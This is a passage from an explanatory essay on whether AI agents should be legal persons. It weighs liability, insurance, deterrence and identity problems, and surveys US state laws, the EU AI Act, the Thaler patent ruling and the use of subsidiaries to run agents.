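Supporters of legal personhood for AI point out that a legal person doesn't need a mind. A company has no feelings or intentions apart from those of its people, and New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017. Lawrence Solum examined AI personhood in his 1992 paper *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, and one of his test cases was an AI that manages a trust.

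Legal personhood for agents is attractive in practice because a victim would know whom to sue. If the invoice agent were a legal person with its own insurance, a supplier could claim against it directly and leave the model developer, the software company and the customer to argue about who should pay the premiums. The agent could also make contracts in its own name, which might settle who is bound by the two-year coffee contract.

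The money would still have to come from people or companies. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argue in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017) that legal personality for AI could shield those people and companies from liability. Suppose a company gives its agent $1,000 to own, and the agent loses $50,000 of a customer's money. If only the agent is liable, the customer still loses $49,000. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring $50,000 of insurance, but they could require the company to buy it without making the agent a legal person.

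An agent would also be difficult to punish. A fine deters a company because the people who run it want to keep its money. An agent may have no similar interest in keeping money, and its owner can delete it and start another. In the 2019 report *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*, an expert group that advised the European Commission concluded that autonomous systems did not need legal personality for liability purposes.

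It is also unclear what the legal person would be. The 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face evaluation might be 1,200 persons, one for each running copy, or a single person if the law attached personality to the model. If the company then updated the model, a court would have to decide whether the new version was liable for the old one's debts. Company law avoids this problem with a register, a fixed name and directors who are natural persons.

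Some people instead argue for legal personality because an AI might one day have experiences or interests that deserve protection. This argument is about what people owe an AI, so it would not show that the AI should pay for the harm it does.

Current law mostly excludes AI from legal personhood. A 2022 Idaho law denies personhood to AI, animals and natural features. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of "person" in 2023, and Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI in 2024. The EU AI Act indirectly has a similar effect, because it requires providers and deployers to be natural or legal persons or public bodies. An AI agent that delegates work to another agent is therefore not a deployer under the Act, and the duties stay with the organisation behind it.

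Some legal roles exclude both AI systems and companies. In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that the inventor named in a patent application must be a natural person.

These exclusions do not stop anyone from running an agent through a company, which is a legal person. Shawn Bayern argued in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015) that flexible American company law might allow software to control a limited liability company with no human members. His reading is controversial, but a simpler arrangement needs no new legal theory. A business can set up a subsidiary, give it $1,000 and let it run the invoice agent. The subsidiary is then liable for the agent's mistakes, but it may have no money left to pay a supplier who wins $50,000 in court. Courts sometimes make the parent company pay, but they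 usually need evidence of abuse or of the parent's own fault. A supplier would be safer asking for proof of insurance before dealing with the agent.
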